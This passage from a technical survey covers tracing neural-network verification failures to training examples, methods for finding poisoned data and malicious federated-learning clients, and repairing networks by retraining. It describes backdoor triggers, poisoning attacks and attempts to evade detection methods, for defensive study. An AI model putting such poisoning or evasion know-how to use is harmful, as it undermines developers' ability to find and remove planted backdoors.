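As d shrinks, x_d approaches x* and the two limits converge. The gradient of the worst-case margin therefore equals the gradient of the margin at x*, even though the worst input may move. So the influence formula, applied at the true worst input, also estimates the change in the worst-case margin.

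If several inputs tie for worst, the change in W is the smallest value of d·∇M among them. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) uses this form of the theorem to study attackers who alter a model's weights. An attacker can lower the worst case by lowering the margin at any one of the tied inputs, but a developer has to raise the margin at all of them to improve it.

In the example with margin 0.1 + θu, every perturbation gives the same margin at θ = 0. The gradient at u = 1 points towards raising θ, but the worst-case margin is 0.1 − |θ|, so any change in θ reduces it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), an influential paper on robust training, claimed that the gradient at any single worst input gives a direction of improvement. Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproved this with a counterexample and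 proposed a method that chooses better directions. They acknowledge that the standard method still performs better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and that current theory cannot explain why.

Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find, which may not be the worst. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the gradient can mislead if the input is far from the worst one. Consider a margin of |u − θ| − 0.1, which two ReLUs can compute. If θ lies between −1 and 1, the worst perturbation is u = θ, and its margin is always −0.1. Suppose a verifier returns u = θ + 0.05, where the margin is −0.05. Lowering θ by 0.1 raises the margin at that input to 0.05, so attribution would identify the training examples that keep θ high as the cause. But removing them only moves the worst input, and the property still fails by 0.1.

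A developer tracing a failure should have the verifier minimise the margin over the box, which takes longer than finding just one violation. It also helps to collect several inputs with nearly the lowest margin, estimate how removing training examples would change the margin at each, and use the smallest predicted margin. This can still miss an input that has the lowest margin only after retraining.

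The last example also violates a condition of the theorem, because the margin has no gradient at the example's worst input, which lies exactly where the ReLUs switch. This can easily happen in ReLU networks, since a piecewise linear function reaches its minimum over a box at a corner of one of its linear pieces. Smoothing the ReLUs, as Koh and Liang smoothed their loss, might fix this, but they tested smoothing on single predictions, not worst-case margins.

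*Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions* (Deng, Dwork and colleagues, 2020) introduced the adversarial influence function, which estimates how training for robustness changes a model compared with ordinary training. Although its name resembles that of the influence function, it does not identify the training examples that caused a violation.

### Attributing a violating pair

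When a pair of inputs x and x′ violates a limit on how much a score may change, the quantity to attribute to training examples is the difference f(x)ᵢ − f(x′)ᵢ. The set of allowed pairs does not depend on the weights, so Danskin's theorem applies to the pair as it does to a single input. A training example's influence on the violation is then its influence on the score at x minus its influence on the score at x′, so an example that raises both scores equally has no effect on the violation.

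With a margin threshold δ, removing training examples can end the violation either by restoring the class at x′ or by reducing the margin at x below δ. In the second case, the pair satisfies the property only because the network has become less certain about x, even though its answer there may have been correct. A developer should therefore compute the influence on each input separately before deciding which examples to remove.

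A developer may also want to know which training examples raise the smallest safe threshold. Here the set of eligible pairs does depend on the weights, because x′ must lie in the rival class, so the calculation has to include that condition. For example, the one-input classifier from earlier has a score difference of 4x − 2. With ε = 0.05, its worst pair is x = 0.55 and x′ = 0.5, and its threshold is 0.2. If removing an example raises the coefficient of x from 4 to 5, the score difference at x = 0.55 rises by 0.55. But the decision boundary also moves, and the threshold, which is 0.05 times the coefficient, rises by only 0.05. An attribution based on x alone would therefore give eleven times the actual effect. Subtracting the rise at x′, which is 0.5, corrects this.

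In general, the effect at x′ is multiplied by a weight called a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the threshold would rise if the condition on x′ were slightly looser. In this example the weight is 1.

### Do the estimates match retraining?

Several studies have found that influence functions poorly predict the results of retraining deep networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) gives two possible reasons: networks that start from different random weights can reach nearly the same loss with very different final weights, and the curvature of the loss affects the estimates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the linear estimate can fail when retraining would change the weights a lot, and that influence functions do not certify robustness.

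Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, reply that the comparison with retraining is noisy. Removing one example from a large dataset shifts the results much less than changing the random seed does. If the shift is a tenth of the standard deviation between seeds, a researcher needs about 1,600 networks trained with the example and 1,600 without it for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift at the 5 per cent significance level. A weak correlation across a handful of retrained networks is therefore poor evidence against an attribution method.

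They also give influence functions a new justification that does not assume the loss has a single minimum. Unrolled differentiation, which takes more computation, tracks the effect of an example through every training step. They prove that, under certain conditions, its estimates converge to those of influence functions as training continues, apart from changes in directions where the loss is flat. In a test on concrete-strength data, the correlation between the two methods' estimates reached about 0.9 late in training. The proof assumes the curvature of the loss changes smoothly with the weights, so it does not strictly cover ReLU networks.

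Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that attribution should predict how removing data changes the whole distribution of results across seeds, not just the average. In a small regression problem, removing one example shifted the average prediction most, but removing a different one changed the distribution most, making predictions far more variable between seeds. On MNIST, they predicted that removing certain examples would change the variance much more than the average, and retraining confirmed this.

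This approach suits robustness because certification scores vary so much between seeds, as Le and Cao found. For example, if the worst-case margin at some input is normally distributed across seeds, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1, about 31 per cent of the networks violate the property. If removing some training examples cuts the standard deviation to 0.03 without changing the mean, only about 5 per cent do. An attribution based on means would give those examples a score of zero.

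Others question whether retraining is the right comparison. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, consider someone who has the training data and the final model but cannot repeat the training, as often happens with published models. They propose training the model further, once on all the data and once without the example, and averaging the difference over several random orders of the data. Comparing the two runs removes the effect of the extra training.

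Methods that compare gradients gave good estimates by this standard at first but became less accurate as training continued. Influence functions were more stable but never as accurate as these simpler methods at their best. The appropriate standard depends on the planned repair. Further training shows how a developer could adjust the existing network, while retraining from several seeds shows whether the data would cause the same failure again.

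For larger networks, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduce *TRAK*, which treats the trained network as linear in its weights and compresses the gradients with random projections. They report that it matches methods that need thousands of trained models while using only a handful. They tested it on ImageNet classifiers and language models, but attributed individual outputs rather than worst-case margins.

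### What certified attribution guarantees

TRAK scores can change considerably when the training data change slightly. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, compute an interval around each score that is meant to contain the score for every training distribution within a chosen distance of the original. If the intervals of two examples do not overlap, the method certifies their order in the ranking. On CIFAR-10, it certified 68.7 per cent of ranking pairs, while a version using ordinary Euclidean distance certified none.

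The improvement comes from measuring distance differently. TRAK multiplies by the inverse of a matrix that describes how the network's features vary, which greatly magnifies changes in directions where the features hardly vary. Li, Li and Chen measure changes to the data on the same scale, so a change in one of those directions counts as large. This reduced the Lipschitz constant of the scores from about 77 million to 1 million. However, the same numerical radius covers different changes under the two measures, so the results of 68.7 per cent and zero are not directly comparable.

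The experiment trained only the network's last layer, which has 5,130 weights, on fixed features. The certificates cover only the stability of the scores, and a stable ranking can still be wrong. To check accuracy, the group removed the top-ranked examples from MNIST and retrained a small network. Its test loss rose 2.1 times as fast as after random removals. This shows that the scores contain some information, but not that they explain any particular error.

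The guarantee is weakest for inputs unlike the training data, such as the counterexamples that look like noise, which a global verifier often returns. The intervals for these inputs should be very wide, but the algorithm caps the quantity that widens them at twice its highest value in the training set. When the cap applies, the interval is narrower than Li, Li and Chen's theorem requires, so the certificate no longer follows from the theorem, even though they describe the cap as conservative.

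That quantity, self-influence, is a form of leverage, and it can help find labelling errors even without a counterexample. After Li, Li and Chen corrupted 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels, the 20 per cent of examples with the highest self-influence contained 94.1 per cent of the corrupted ones. But an example can have high leverage without being wrong. In the least-squares example, the point with the most leverage was (2, 2), which lies on the line y = x.

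Scores for individual examples, certified or not, can mislead when a dataset contains near-duplicates, because removing one copy changes little while the others remain. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores whole subsets by how much removing them would increase the model's uncertainty about a given input. This favours varied subsets over several copies of the same information. Because the score measures uncertainty, a high value does not mean that removing the subset would correct a confident mistake.

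### Tracing label bias by retraining

In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) ask whether changing a few possibly biased training labels would change a network's prediction for one person. They retrain the network to find out, instead of estimating the effect. To choose which labels to change, they combine two rankings of the training examples. One is based on how similar each example's activation pattern is to that person's. The other treats the network as a linear regression, in which every prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels.

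In the least-squares example, the weights for f(1) are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/6, so correcting the last label from −2 to 1 raises f(1) by 3/6, from 0.5 to 1. This result is exact, unlike the earlier estimate for removing a point, because changing a label does not affect the curvature. For a neural network, these weights are only a guide, so Kim and colleagues change the highest-ranked labels, retrain, and check the prediction.

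On three small datasets, they could also try every eligible change of a single label. In 65 of 313 test cases, at least one such change altered the prediction. Their method found one in 61 of those 65 cases after trying at most about a tenth of the eligible labels. Random choice found one in 31 cases, and choosing the nearest examples found one in 28. On four larger datasets, where they allowed changes to 0.1 per cent of the labels, their method succeeded in 113 of 800 cases, while each of the alternatives succeeded in 39.

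A successful change shows that the prediction depends on those labels, but someone who knows the data still has to judge whether the labels are biased. Near the decision boundary, a new random seed alone might also have changed the prediction.

On one of the small datasets, the fastest influence function took almost an hour per test case and the slowest about 70 hours, while retraining the network took about a third of a second. Trying every eligible label this way, at most 197 per person, would have taken about a minute. For small networks, retraining can therefore be quicker and more reliable than estimating its result with influence functions.

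### Connecting a global verifier to attribution

A limited literature search found no system that feeds a global verifier's counterexamples into an attribution method, although one may exist. The closest method, by Kim and colleagues, can select people for whom the network's answer stays the same when a protected attribute changes, and then test whether that answer depends on biased labels. It therefore looks for hidden problems in cases that pass a fairness check, while tracing a violation would start from a case that fails. Earlier work, such as *Gradient Similarity* (2018), used influence functions to detect adversarial inputs but not to explain why the network was vulnerable to them.

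The methods needed to trace a counterexample to training examples already exist. A verifier such as VHAGaR returns a violating pair of inputs with a large margin. The developer can compute the gradients at both inputs, rank the training examples by their influence on the violation, and retrain without the highest-ranked ones. A fair test also needs networks retrained after removing the same number of examples at random, to show whether the improvement depends on which examples the developer removed.

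Verification would probably take most of the time. Testing 20 possible removals with ten seeds each produces 200 networks. If they are as small as those of Kim and colleagues, training them takes a few minutes at most. If VHAGaR needs its full three hours for each network, checking a single pair of classes in all 200 takes 25 days on one machine. For networks this small, attribution would therefore be useful mainly for reducing the number of retrained networks to verify.

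## Tracing a failure to the party that supplied the data

Attribution methods produce a list of training examples. To find out who supplied those examples, a developer also needs a record of where each one came from. This matters most when someone may have inserted examples on purpose to make the trained network fail, an attack known as data poisoning. Most of the tracing methods below assume such an attack, although a careless labelling contractor can cause a similar failure.

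### Why influence does not establish responsibility

A training example can strongly influence a wrong prediction even if it is accurate. In Koh and Liang's hospital experiment, the records of the four most influential children were correct. The model failed because 20 other children were missing from the training data, so whoever supplied the four records was not at fault. The missing children had no influence scores because only examples in the training data receive them.

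A supplier's influence on a network does not show what the supplier intended. A wrong label changes the weights in the same way whether it was deliberate or a mistake, and a supplier who tried to poison the network and failed may have almost no influence on it.

Several suppliers can also cause a failure together. Suppose a network fails whenever its training set contains at least 100 examples with a certain false label. If suppliers A and B each delivered 60 of them, removing either supplier's data ends the failure. If each delivered 120, the failure persists until the developer removes both suppliers' data, so a test that leaves out one supplier at a time finds no cause.

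Even with a correct list of bad examples, an investigator may blame the wrong party. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) note in *Poison Forensics* that training data often pass through several layers of collectors, labellers and brokers, and that an attacker may also break into a server. A useful record would therefore show who provided each input, who labelled it and who changed it later, and include a digital fingerprint of the file at every handover. If an attacker altered images on the developer's own server, the files would no longer match the fingerprints taken at delivery, which would clear the supplier. Shan and colleagues consider it an open problem to keep such records accurate and safe from tampering.

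### How Poison Forensics works

Many poisoning attacks install a backdoor. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a yellow square, to some training images and gives them all the same false label. The trained network behaves normally on images without the trigger but assigns the false label to images with it.

Poison Forensics starts from one such misclassified input and its wrong label. The developer needs the network, the training procedure and the complete training set, but does not need to know what kind of attack took place. The method has five steps:

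1. For every training example, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of the last layer, as if the correct answer were an equal probability for every class. This estimates how the weights would change if the network forgot the example.
2. Divide the examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. Make the network unlearn one cluster. To do this, train it further to give equal probabilities for the examples in that cluster and the usual labels for all the others.
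4. Run the misclassified input through the new network. If the wrong label is at least as probable as before, discard the cluster as innocent.
5. Divide the remaining examples again and repeat until no further cluster can be discarded. Whatever is left is the suspected poison.

The fourth step relies on the argument that removing innocent examples should not weaken the attack, because it increases the share of poison in the remaining data. In one test on CIFAR-10, the average loss for the wrong label was 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91 per cent. Unlearning an innocent cluster reduced the loss to 0.02 (98 per cent), while unlearning a poisoned one raised it to 6.91 (0.1 per cent).

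Shan and colleagues work with groups of examples because a poisoning attack usually needs many examples, each of which contributes little. When they used influence functions to rank examples individually on the same attack, precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that are flagged) were both below 69 per cent. On ImageNet, the influence computation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

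### Six attacks and what the results depend on

The tests covered six attacks. In three of them (BadNet, Trojan and Physical Backdoor), the attacker could change the labels. The other three (Bullseye Polytope, Witches' Brew and a malware backdoor) altered the examples but kept plausible labels, which makes the poisoned examples harder to spot. Each row of the table is an average over 1,000 misclassified inputs.

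| Attack | Training data | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | CIFAR-10 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 11 |
| BadNet | ImageNet | 99.1 | 99.1 | 143 |
| Trojan | faces, 2.6 million images | 99.8 | 99.9 | 209 |
| Physical Backdoor | faces, 762 images | 99.5 | 97.1 | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 19 |
| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 99.3 | 97.4 | 202 |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 99.7 | 96.8 | 21 |
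| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 99.1 | 97.9 | 194 |
| Malware backdoor | 600,000 software files | 99.2 | 98.2 | 58 |

The headline figures of 98.4 per cent precision and 96.8 per cent recall are therefore the worst results in the table, not the averages.

The poisoned examples that the method missed tended to be harmless. In the physical attack, which used a pair of glasses as the trigger, removing the missed photographs lowered the attack's success rate by only 0.08 per cent, while removing the same number of poisoned photographs at random lowered it by 1.02 per cent. These misses hardly matter to someone who wants to stop the failure. But if they included all of one malicious supplier's photographs, that supplier would escape notice.

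The method assumes that the attacker has poisoned no more than half of the training set and has not interfered with the training itself. Slides from a course at Northeastern University raise two further doubts. The first is whether the loss on a single misclassified input represents the whole attack, especially for attacks more sophisticated than BadNet. The second is whether the unlearning step makes the network forget, since the network might simply learn to recognise the cluster and assign every class equal probability. The CIFAR-10 result provides some evidence against the second doubt. With ten classes, equal probabilities give a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, so the reported loss of 6.91 means that the network gave the wrong label a probability well below one in ten.

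*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports a later test that revealed a more serious weakness in Poison Forensics. The test used an unbalanced selection of 20,431 CIFAR-10 images, with a tenth of them poisoned and one of the larger classes as the attacker's label. Poison Forensics found all the poisoned images but also flagged 18.9 per cent of the clean ones. It therefore flagged about 3,500 clean images and 2,000 poisoned ones, a precision of 37 per cent. Jia, Fang and colleagues developed a competing method, but their result deserves attention because real datasets are often unbalanced.

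Shan and colleagues also tested ways an attacker who knows the method might try to evade it. They write in their summary that the most effective one lowered precision and recall by less than four points, but one of their tables shows precision falling from 99.8 to 94.1 per cent. That evasion attempt also reduced the attack's own success rate from 99.8 to 21 per cent.

### When the failure is not due to poisoning

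A network can misclassify an input without any poisoning, and then there may be no supplier to find. Poison Forensics checks for this by unlearning each of the first two clusters separately. If the misclassification weakens both times, the method can discard neither cluster, so it stops and concludes that poisoning was not the cause. Shan and colleagues tested the check on ordinary errors and four kinds of adversarial attack, with 100 inputs of each kind for each of five datasets, and it correctly ruled out poisoning every time.

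Like most counterexamples from a robustness verifier, the adversarial attacks in this test are small changes to an input that exploit a network trained on clean data. Given a typical counterexample, Poison Forensics will therefore probably stop after the first round without identifying any training examples. That result is correct if nobody poisoned the data, but the data may still have other problems, such as honest labelling errors or a lack of examples in some region.

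An attacker might also construct an input so that the trace leads to an innocent supplier. Shan and colleagues leave this "false flag" problem to future work and recommend that a person confirm any result before it has lasting consequences. They point out that the attacker would need access to the training data and would have to solve a harder problem than usual.

### Δ-Influence and the collapse of influence scores

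Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, return to influence functions but examine how the scores change, not how large they are. They also start from a single misclassified image. After computing the influence of every training example on the wrong prediction, they pair the image with a random label, blur, rotate or recolour it, and compute the scores again. For training example i and transformation j,

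Δ(i, j) = influence of i on the transformed image − influence of i on the original image

A poisoned example strengthens the link between the attacker's pattern and the attacker's label. The transformation breaks that link, so the example's score falls sharply. The scores of clean examples usually change much less and in no consistent direction. In one test on CIFAR-100, the scores of all 125 poisoned images fell under each transformation shown, while those of the 49,875 clean images had no clear trend.

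There are so few poisoned images that if the method wrongly flagged only 0.25 per cent of the clean images, it would flag as many clean images as poisoned ones. Li and colleagues therefore use many transformations and flag an example only if its score falls below a threshold in nearly all of them. If a clean example had an independent 30 per cent chance of scoring below the threshold in each transformation, it would do so in ten out of ten only about six times in a million. Real transformations of the same image are not independent, so the true rate will be higher.

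The tests used a small residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 0.25 to 1 per cent of the images poisoned. The attacks were BadNet, Witches' Brew and an invisible pattern spread across the whole image. Li and colleagues compared the method with five others, including TRAK, and report that removing the examples the method flagged gave the best results in every setting. They set the thresholds by measuring performance on a validation set, which may be harder for a developer facing an unknown attack.

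They also cite earlier work in which retraining without a random half of the poisoned images did not remove a BadNet attack. A developer who retrains without the data of only one of two cooperating suppliers could therefore see no improvement and wrongly conclude that this supplier was innocent.

### FedDebug and faulty clients

In federated learning, each data supplier, called a client, trains a copy of the network on its own examples and sends only the new weights, or the changes to the weights, to a central server. The server averages these contributions and returns the result for another round of training. Hospitals can train a shared network this way without handing over patients' scans.

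The server cannot rank training examples it has never received. But it can identify which client sent each update, so a developer can trace a failure to a client without a separate origin record for every example.

*FedDebug* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) looks for a client whose network behaves unlike the others. The server generates random images and selects up to ten that produce varied patterns of agreement between the clients. It runs every client's network on each image and records which units are active, that is, have an output above 0.003. It then leaves out each client in turn and counts the units that are active in all the remaining networks. The client whose absence gives the highest count is the suspected faulty client.

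Suppose that, on one image, client A activates units 1, 2, 3 and 4, client B activates 1, 2, 3 and 5, client C activates 1, 2 and 3, and client D activates 1 and 6. Removing D leaves three clients that share units 1, 2 and 3, while removing any one of A, B or C leaves three that share only unit 1. FedDebug therefore selects D.

The server has to store each client's model, training settings and reported measurements, such as training loss and response time. Storing this data increased the time the server needed to combine the models by about 48 per cent, but the extra time was only 1.2 per cent of a training round. Finding the faulty client took another 2.1 per cent.

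When one client among 10, 30 or 50 was faulty, FedDebug identified it on every test image in all 36 settings. When several were faulty, its accuracy was 90.3 per cent. These clients were easy to distinguish, however, because Gill and colleagues had changed all their labels. When only 40 per cent of a client's labels were wrong, FedDebug's accuracy was 87.5 per cent for one type of network and about 58 per cent for another. Faults of that size did little damage to the shared network.

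The tests are weak evidence of how the method treats honest clients with unusual data. In half of the settings, clients had different amounts of data, but the mix of classes was random. A specialist clinic that sees mostly one disease could produce a network unlike all the others without making any mistake. The basic algorithm also never returns "no client is at fault", because it always selects the client whose removal leaves the most agreement. A developer should use it only with separate evidence of a problem, and should treat the result as a reason to contact the client. Gill and colleagues give the example of a hospital where inexperienced staff mislabelled scans.

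### FLForensics and malicious clients

Jia and colleagues designed FLForensics to trace a specific misclassified input instead of a general drop in performance. Let x be the input, y its wrong label, wₜ the shared weights in round t, and gᵢₜ the update from client i. If the server applied only this update, with learning rate αₜ, the loss for the wrong label would change by about αₜ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ)·gᵢₜ. A negative change means that the client made the wrong answer more likely. Adding up the changes over the saved rounds in which the client took part, and reversing the sign, gives its influence score:

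sᵢ = −Σ αₜ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ)·gᵢₜ

Using this score alone would lead to false accusations. If the attacker's label is "dog", an honest client with many pictures of dogs also pushes the network towards that answer. A version of the method that used only sᵢ wrongly flagged eight to ten of the 80 honest clients in most of the tests.

FLForensics therefore computes a second score, s′ᵢ, for an input without the attacker's pattern, such as random noise labelled "dog". The honest client with many dog images also raises the probability of "dog" for this input, so it scores high on both. A malicious client has a high sᵢ but a low s′ᵢ, because its updates raise that probability mainly for inputs with the attacker's pattern. Other honest clients score low on both.

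The server groups clients with similar pairs of scores and keeps the groups whose average sᵢ is positive. It then flags any group whose ratio of s′ to s is lower than the ratio for all the kept groups combined. Suppose 20 malicious clients have average scores of s = 8 and s′ = 1, and ten honest clients with many dogs have s = 5 and s′ = 6. The combined ratio is (20 × 1 + 10 × 6)/(20 × 8 + 10 × 5) = 80/210, or about 0.38. The server flags the malicious group, whose ratio is 0.125, but not the honest group, whose ratio is 1.2.

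Jia and colleagues prove that a malicious client's score sᵢ is at least as high as that of an honest client without many examples of the attacker's class, and that its gap s′ᵢ − sᵢ is no larger than any honest client's. The proof assumes that the loss is linear near the current weights and that every client takes part in every saved round. It also assumes that, in each of these rounds, a malicious update lowers the loss on the attacker's input at least as much as an honest update does, and an honest update lowers the loss on an ordinary input at least as much as a malicious one does. The result then follows by summing over the rounds.

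The guarantee allows honest and malicious clients to have equal scores, and it does not prove that the grouping will separate them. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may fail in practice. Their main experiments also fall outside the theorems, because they use random noise where the proof requires a real input and scale every update to the same length.

### How well FLForensics worked

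The experiments covered three attacks on five datasets, usually with 20 malicious clients out of 100. FLForensics classified every client correctly in 11 of the 15 combinations. In the other four, it wrongly flagged at most three honest clients and missed at most two malicious ones. It also worked well when the clients' data differed more than usual, although it missed 15 per cent of the malicious clients in the most uneven test.

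The server saved the shared weights and all the updates every tenth round, which took 3 to 22 gigabytes of storage. With only ten saved rounds instead of 150, the method wrongly flagged three honest clients. Storage grows in proportion to the size of the network, and these networks were small. With a billion four-byte weights, 100 clients and 150 saved rounds, the updates alone would take 60 terabytes. Saved updates are also a privacy risk if someone later breaks into the server.

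Jia and colleagues tested attacks of different strengths on CIFAR-10, including several meant to avoid detection. The table shows some of the results.

| Attack's success rate (%) | Malicious clients missed, of 20 | Honest clients flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 68.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 54.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 20.0 | 7 | 1 |
| 14.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.6 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 10 |

They conclude that attacks that avoid detection also lose most of their effect. The table broadly supports this, but an attack that works one time in five can still cause serious harm, and FLForensics missed about a third of the clients behind it.

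In the last row, the attack rarely worked, yet the method flagged ten honest clients and none of the malicious ones. This can happen because of how the method sets its threshold. The combined ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group always lies at or below it. As a result, the method will flag at least one client whenever any group has a positive average score, even if the misclassification has nothing to do with poisoning.

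A developer therefore needs to check first whether poisoning caused the error. Jia and colleagues propose comparing the two scores and treating the error as ordinary if they are similar in every group. This check correctly classified 96 per cent of 50 attack inputs and 98 per cent of 50 ordinary errors. Ordinary errors are usually far more common than attack inputs, though. At these rates, a developer with 1,000 ordinary errors and ten attack inputs would investigate about 20 of the ordinary errors unnecessarily, along with about ten attack inputs.

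### VPN and the search for a trigger

All these methods apply only after a failure has occurred. In *VPN*, Sun, Usman and colleagues instead state the absence of poisoning as a property that existing verifiers such as Marabou can check. If the check fails, the counterexample is a possible trigger, which they test on the network.

A simple property of this kind takes a set of ordinary images, a class t and a range of possible patches, and requires that

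for every patch in the range, at least one of the images does not change to class t when the patch is added.

A verifier would need one copy of the network for each image, with the same patch in every copy. This extends the two-copy encoding and becomes slow to solve for the same reason. With k images and n uncertain ReLUs per copy, there are up to 2ᵏⁿ combinations of ReLU states. Sun and colleagues reduced the problem by searching for triggers in a small network, and found that these triggers also worked on a larger, better-trained one.

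A proof would cover only the images and patches in the property. If those patches were all small squares, it would not rule out a trigger such as a pair of glasses. It also would not rule out an attack on one particular image that uses no trigger. A counterexample does not necessarily show that the data was poisoned, because a patch that makes the network classify every image as "cat" may simply contain something that looks like a cat, and could work on a network trained entirely on clean data.

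To trace a trigger to a supplier, the developer would first add the trigger to ordinary images and confirm that the deployed network misclassifies them. The developer could then start from one of these images and apply Poison Forensics, Δ-Influence or, in federated learning, FLForensics. The developer could also search the training data for the trigger itself. Shan and colleagues tried this with Neural Cleanse, an older tool that reconstructs triggers without a verifier. On the CIFAR-10 BadNet attack, precision was 98.7 per cent and recall 96.6 per cent, but the tool found no trigger for the glasses or the malware backdoor. After either search, the developer still needs records of where the training examples came from, and should also test whether the trigger stops working after retraining without the suspected examples.

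### From flagged examples to a named supplier

Even a precise list of flagged examples can lead to false accusations if the developer blames every supplier who appears on it. In the CIFAR-10 BadNet test, 5,000 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. At the reported precision and recall, the method flags about 4,945 of them along with 25 clean images. Suppose 100 suppliers delivered 500 images each, and ten of them delivered all the poisoned images. If the 25 mistakes fall at random among the other 90 suppliers, about 22 honest suppliers will have at least one flagged image. The developer can avoid accusing them by comparing the share of each supplier's images that is flagged, because the method flags nearly 99 per cent of a malicious supplier's images and almost none of an honest one's.

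This comparison does not work if 50,000 people contributed one image each. Every accusation would then rest on a single example, and about 25 of the 4,970 people accused would be innocent. At the 37 per cent precision of the unbalanced test, most of the people accused would be innocent. A bad source can also go unnoticed in a large delivery. If a broker passes on 10,000 images and 50 of them come from one bad source, only 0.5 per cent of the broker's images are poisoned. The bad source stands out only if the records name the people who supplied the broker's images.

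Large numbers of small clients cause a similar difficulty in federated learning. With a million clients and 1,500 rounds of 100 clients each, at least 85 per cent of the clients never take part, and few of the others take part more than once. FLForensics relies on adding up a client's effect over several rounds, so its results for 100 clients may not hold at this scale. The trace also identifies only an account. Jia and colleagues count a genuine client as malicious if an attacker has taken it over, so the account's owner may be a victim of the attack.

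Missing records can also distort the result. Suppose a method flags 100 examples, of which 30 came from supplier A and 70 have no recorded origin. A may be the only supplier named just because it kept better records than the others. The developer can still remove all 100 examples, but has no good reason to hold A responsible for the 70. Before holding A responsible for the 30, the developer should check what share of all of A's examples the method flagged.

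## Changing the model and verifying it again

After identifying bad examples, the developer still has to repair the network that learned from them by changing its training data or its weights, and then run the verifier on the new version. The table lists repairs for common causes of a violation.

| Diagnosis | Repair | Guarantee before re-verification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Correct them and retrain | None |
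| Poisoned examples | Remove them and retrain from scratch | The removed examples no longer affect the weights |
| Missing conditions | Collect examples of them and retrain | None |
| No clear source in the data | Train on counterexamples | None |
| A small known set of failing inputs, with retraining impractical | Edit the weights | With provable repair, the property holds on that set |

### Removing, relabelling and unlearning

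Correcting a wrong label is usually better than deleting the example, because the training set may contain few others like it. Deletion makes more sense if nobody can establish the right label or if the input contains an attacker's trigger. When missing data caused the failure, deletion can make it worse. In Koh and Liang's hospital experiment, removing the four most influential records would have left no children in the training set.

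Machine unlearning tries to produce the network that training would have produced without chosen examples, but without training from scratch. Poison Forensics uses a rough form of unlearning to find the examples responsible for a failure. Even perfect unlearning may not repair the network, because a network trained without those examples can also violate the property.

Unlearning a mislabelled point may not remove the violation if the dataset contains duplicates of it. In the least-squares example, the mislabelled point (1, −2) pulled f(1) down to 0.5, below the required 0.75. If the dataset contains that point twice, f(1) is 1/7, or about 0.14. Unlearning one copy raises it only to 0.5, so the developer must remove the other copy too. Unlearning can also correct the known counterexample while another input in the same box becomes the worst one. If the violation comes from a gap in the data,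 unlearning can't fix it because there is no faulty point to remove.

### What the lane-following study found

A counterexample made of pixel values seldom shows which kind of data is missing. *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems* (Serrano, Sylla and Warren, 2020) obtained more informative counterexamples from a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marker. The paper described the car's position by two numbers, its distance from the marker and its yaw (the angle between the car's heading and the marker). A second network, the decoder, turned these numbers into a 16-by-16-pixel image of the road. Together the two networks formed a function with only two inputs, and the solver checked whether the estimate was always within 0.25 metres of the true distance.

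They divided the positions into 400 cells, each about 13 centimetres by half a degree. The solver verified 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and reached no answer for 126. Some counterexamples were close to the marker at negative yaw, and the others were at the far end of the range, about 3 metres away, at positive yaw.

A developer can compare such positions with the training set. If the failing cells contain far fewer training images than the proved ones, the developer knows where to drive the car to collect more. If the numbers are similar, the failures probably have another cause.

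Serrano and colleagues suggest that the decoder could also generate training images around the failures, but they did not test retraining. Generated images might well help with intermediate camera angles, since the original images cover only fixed steps of rotation. They can't show conditions missing from the decoder's training data, such as a wet road.

Both networks learned from images of the same simulated road. Where images were scarce, the decoder may have drawn the road badly, and the distance network may have failed only for that reason. The developer can check this by rendering the same position in the simulator and running the distance network on that image.

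In a second experiment, the decoder also produced lane markers with gaps. The solver proved 89 of 242 cells and found counterexamples in 88, although the permitted error was twice as large. The distance network and the range of positions also differed, so the results do not show how much of the change came from the gaps.

### Training on counterexamples

Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, recommend amplifying the verifier's counterexamples and using them to retrain the network. A developer would label each counterexample correctly, add it to the training set along with slightly varied copies, retrain, and verify again. They report no measurements, so readers can't tell from their guidance how many rounds this takes or how often it succeeds.

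Fixing the network will probably take several rounds of retraining and verification. Afzal and colleagues found that a box containing one counterexample often contains others. Retraining can therefore correct the reported input and leave its neighbours wrong. To detect this, the developer should keep some counterexamples out of training. If the new network handles the counterexamples it was trained on but fails on the rest, it has memorised the training ones.

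A counterexample also needs a correct label before it can go into the training set. If both inputs in a violating pair are visual noise, neither has a correct label. Restricting the verifier to realistic inputs, as with the decoder above, also avoids training the model on images that nobody will submit.

### Finding and changing the responsible units

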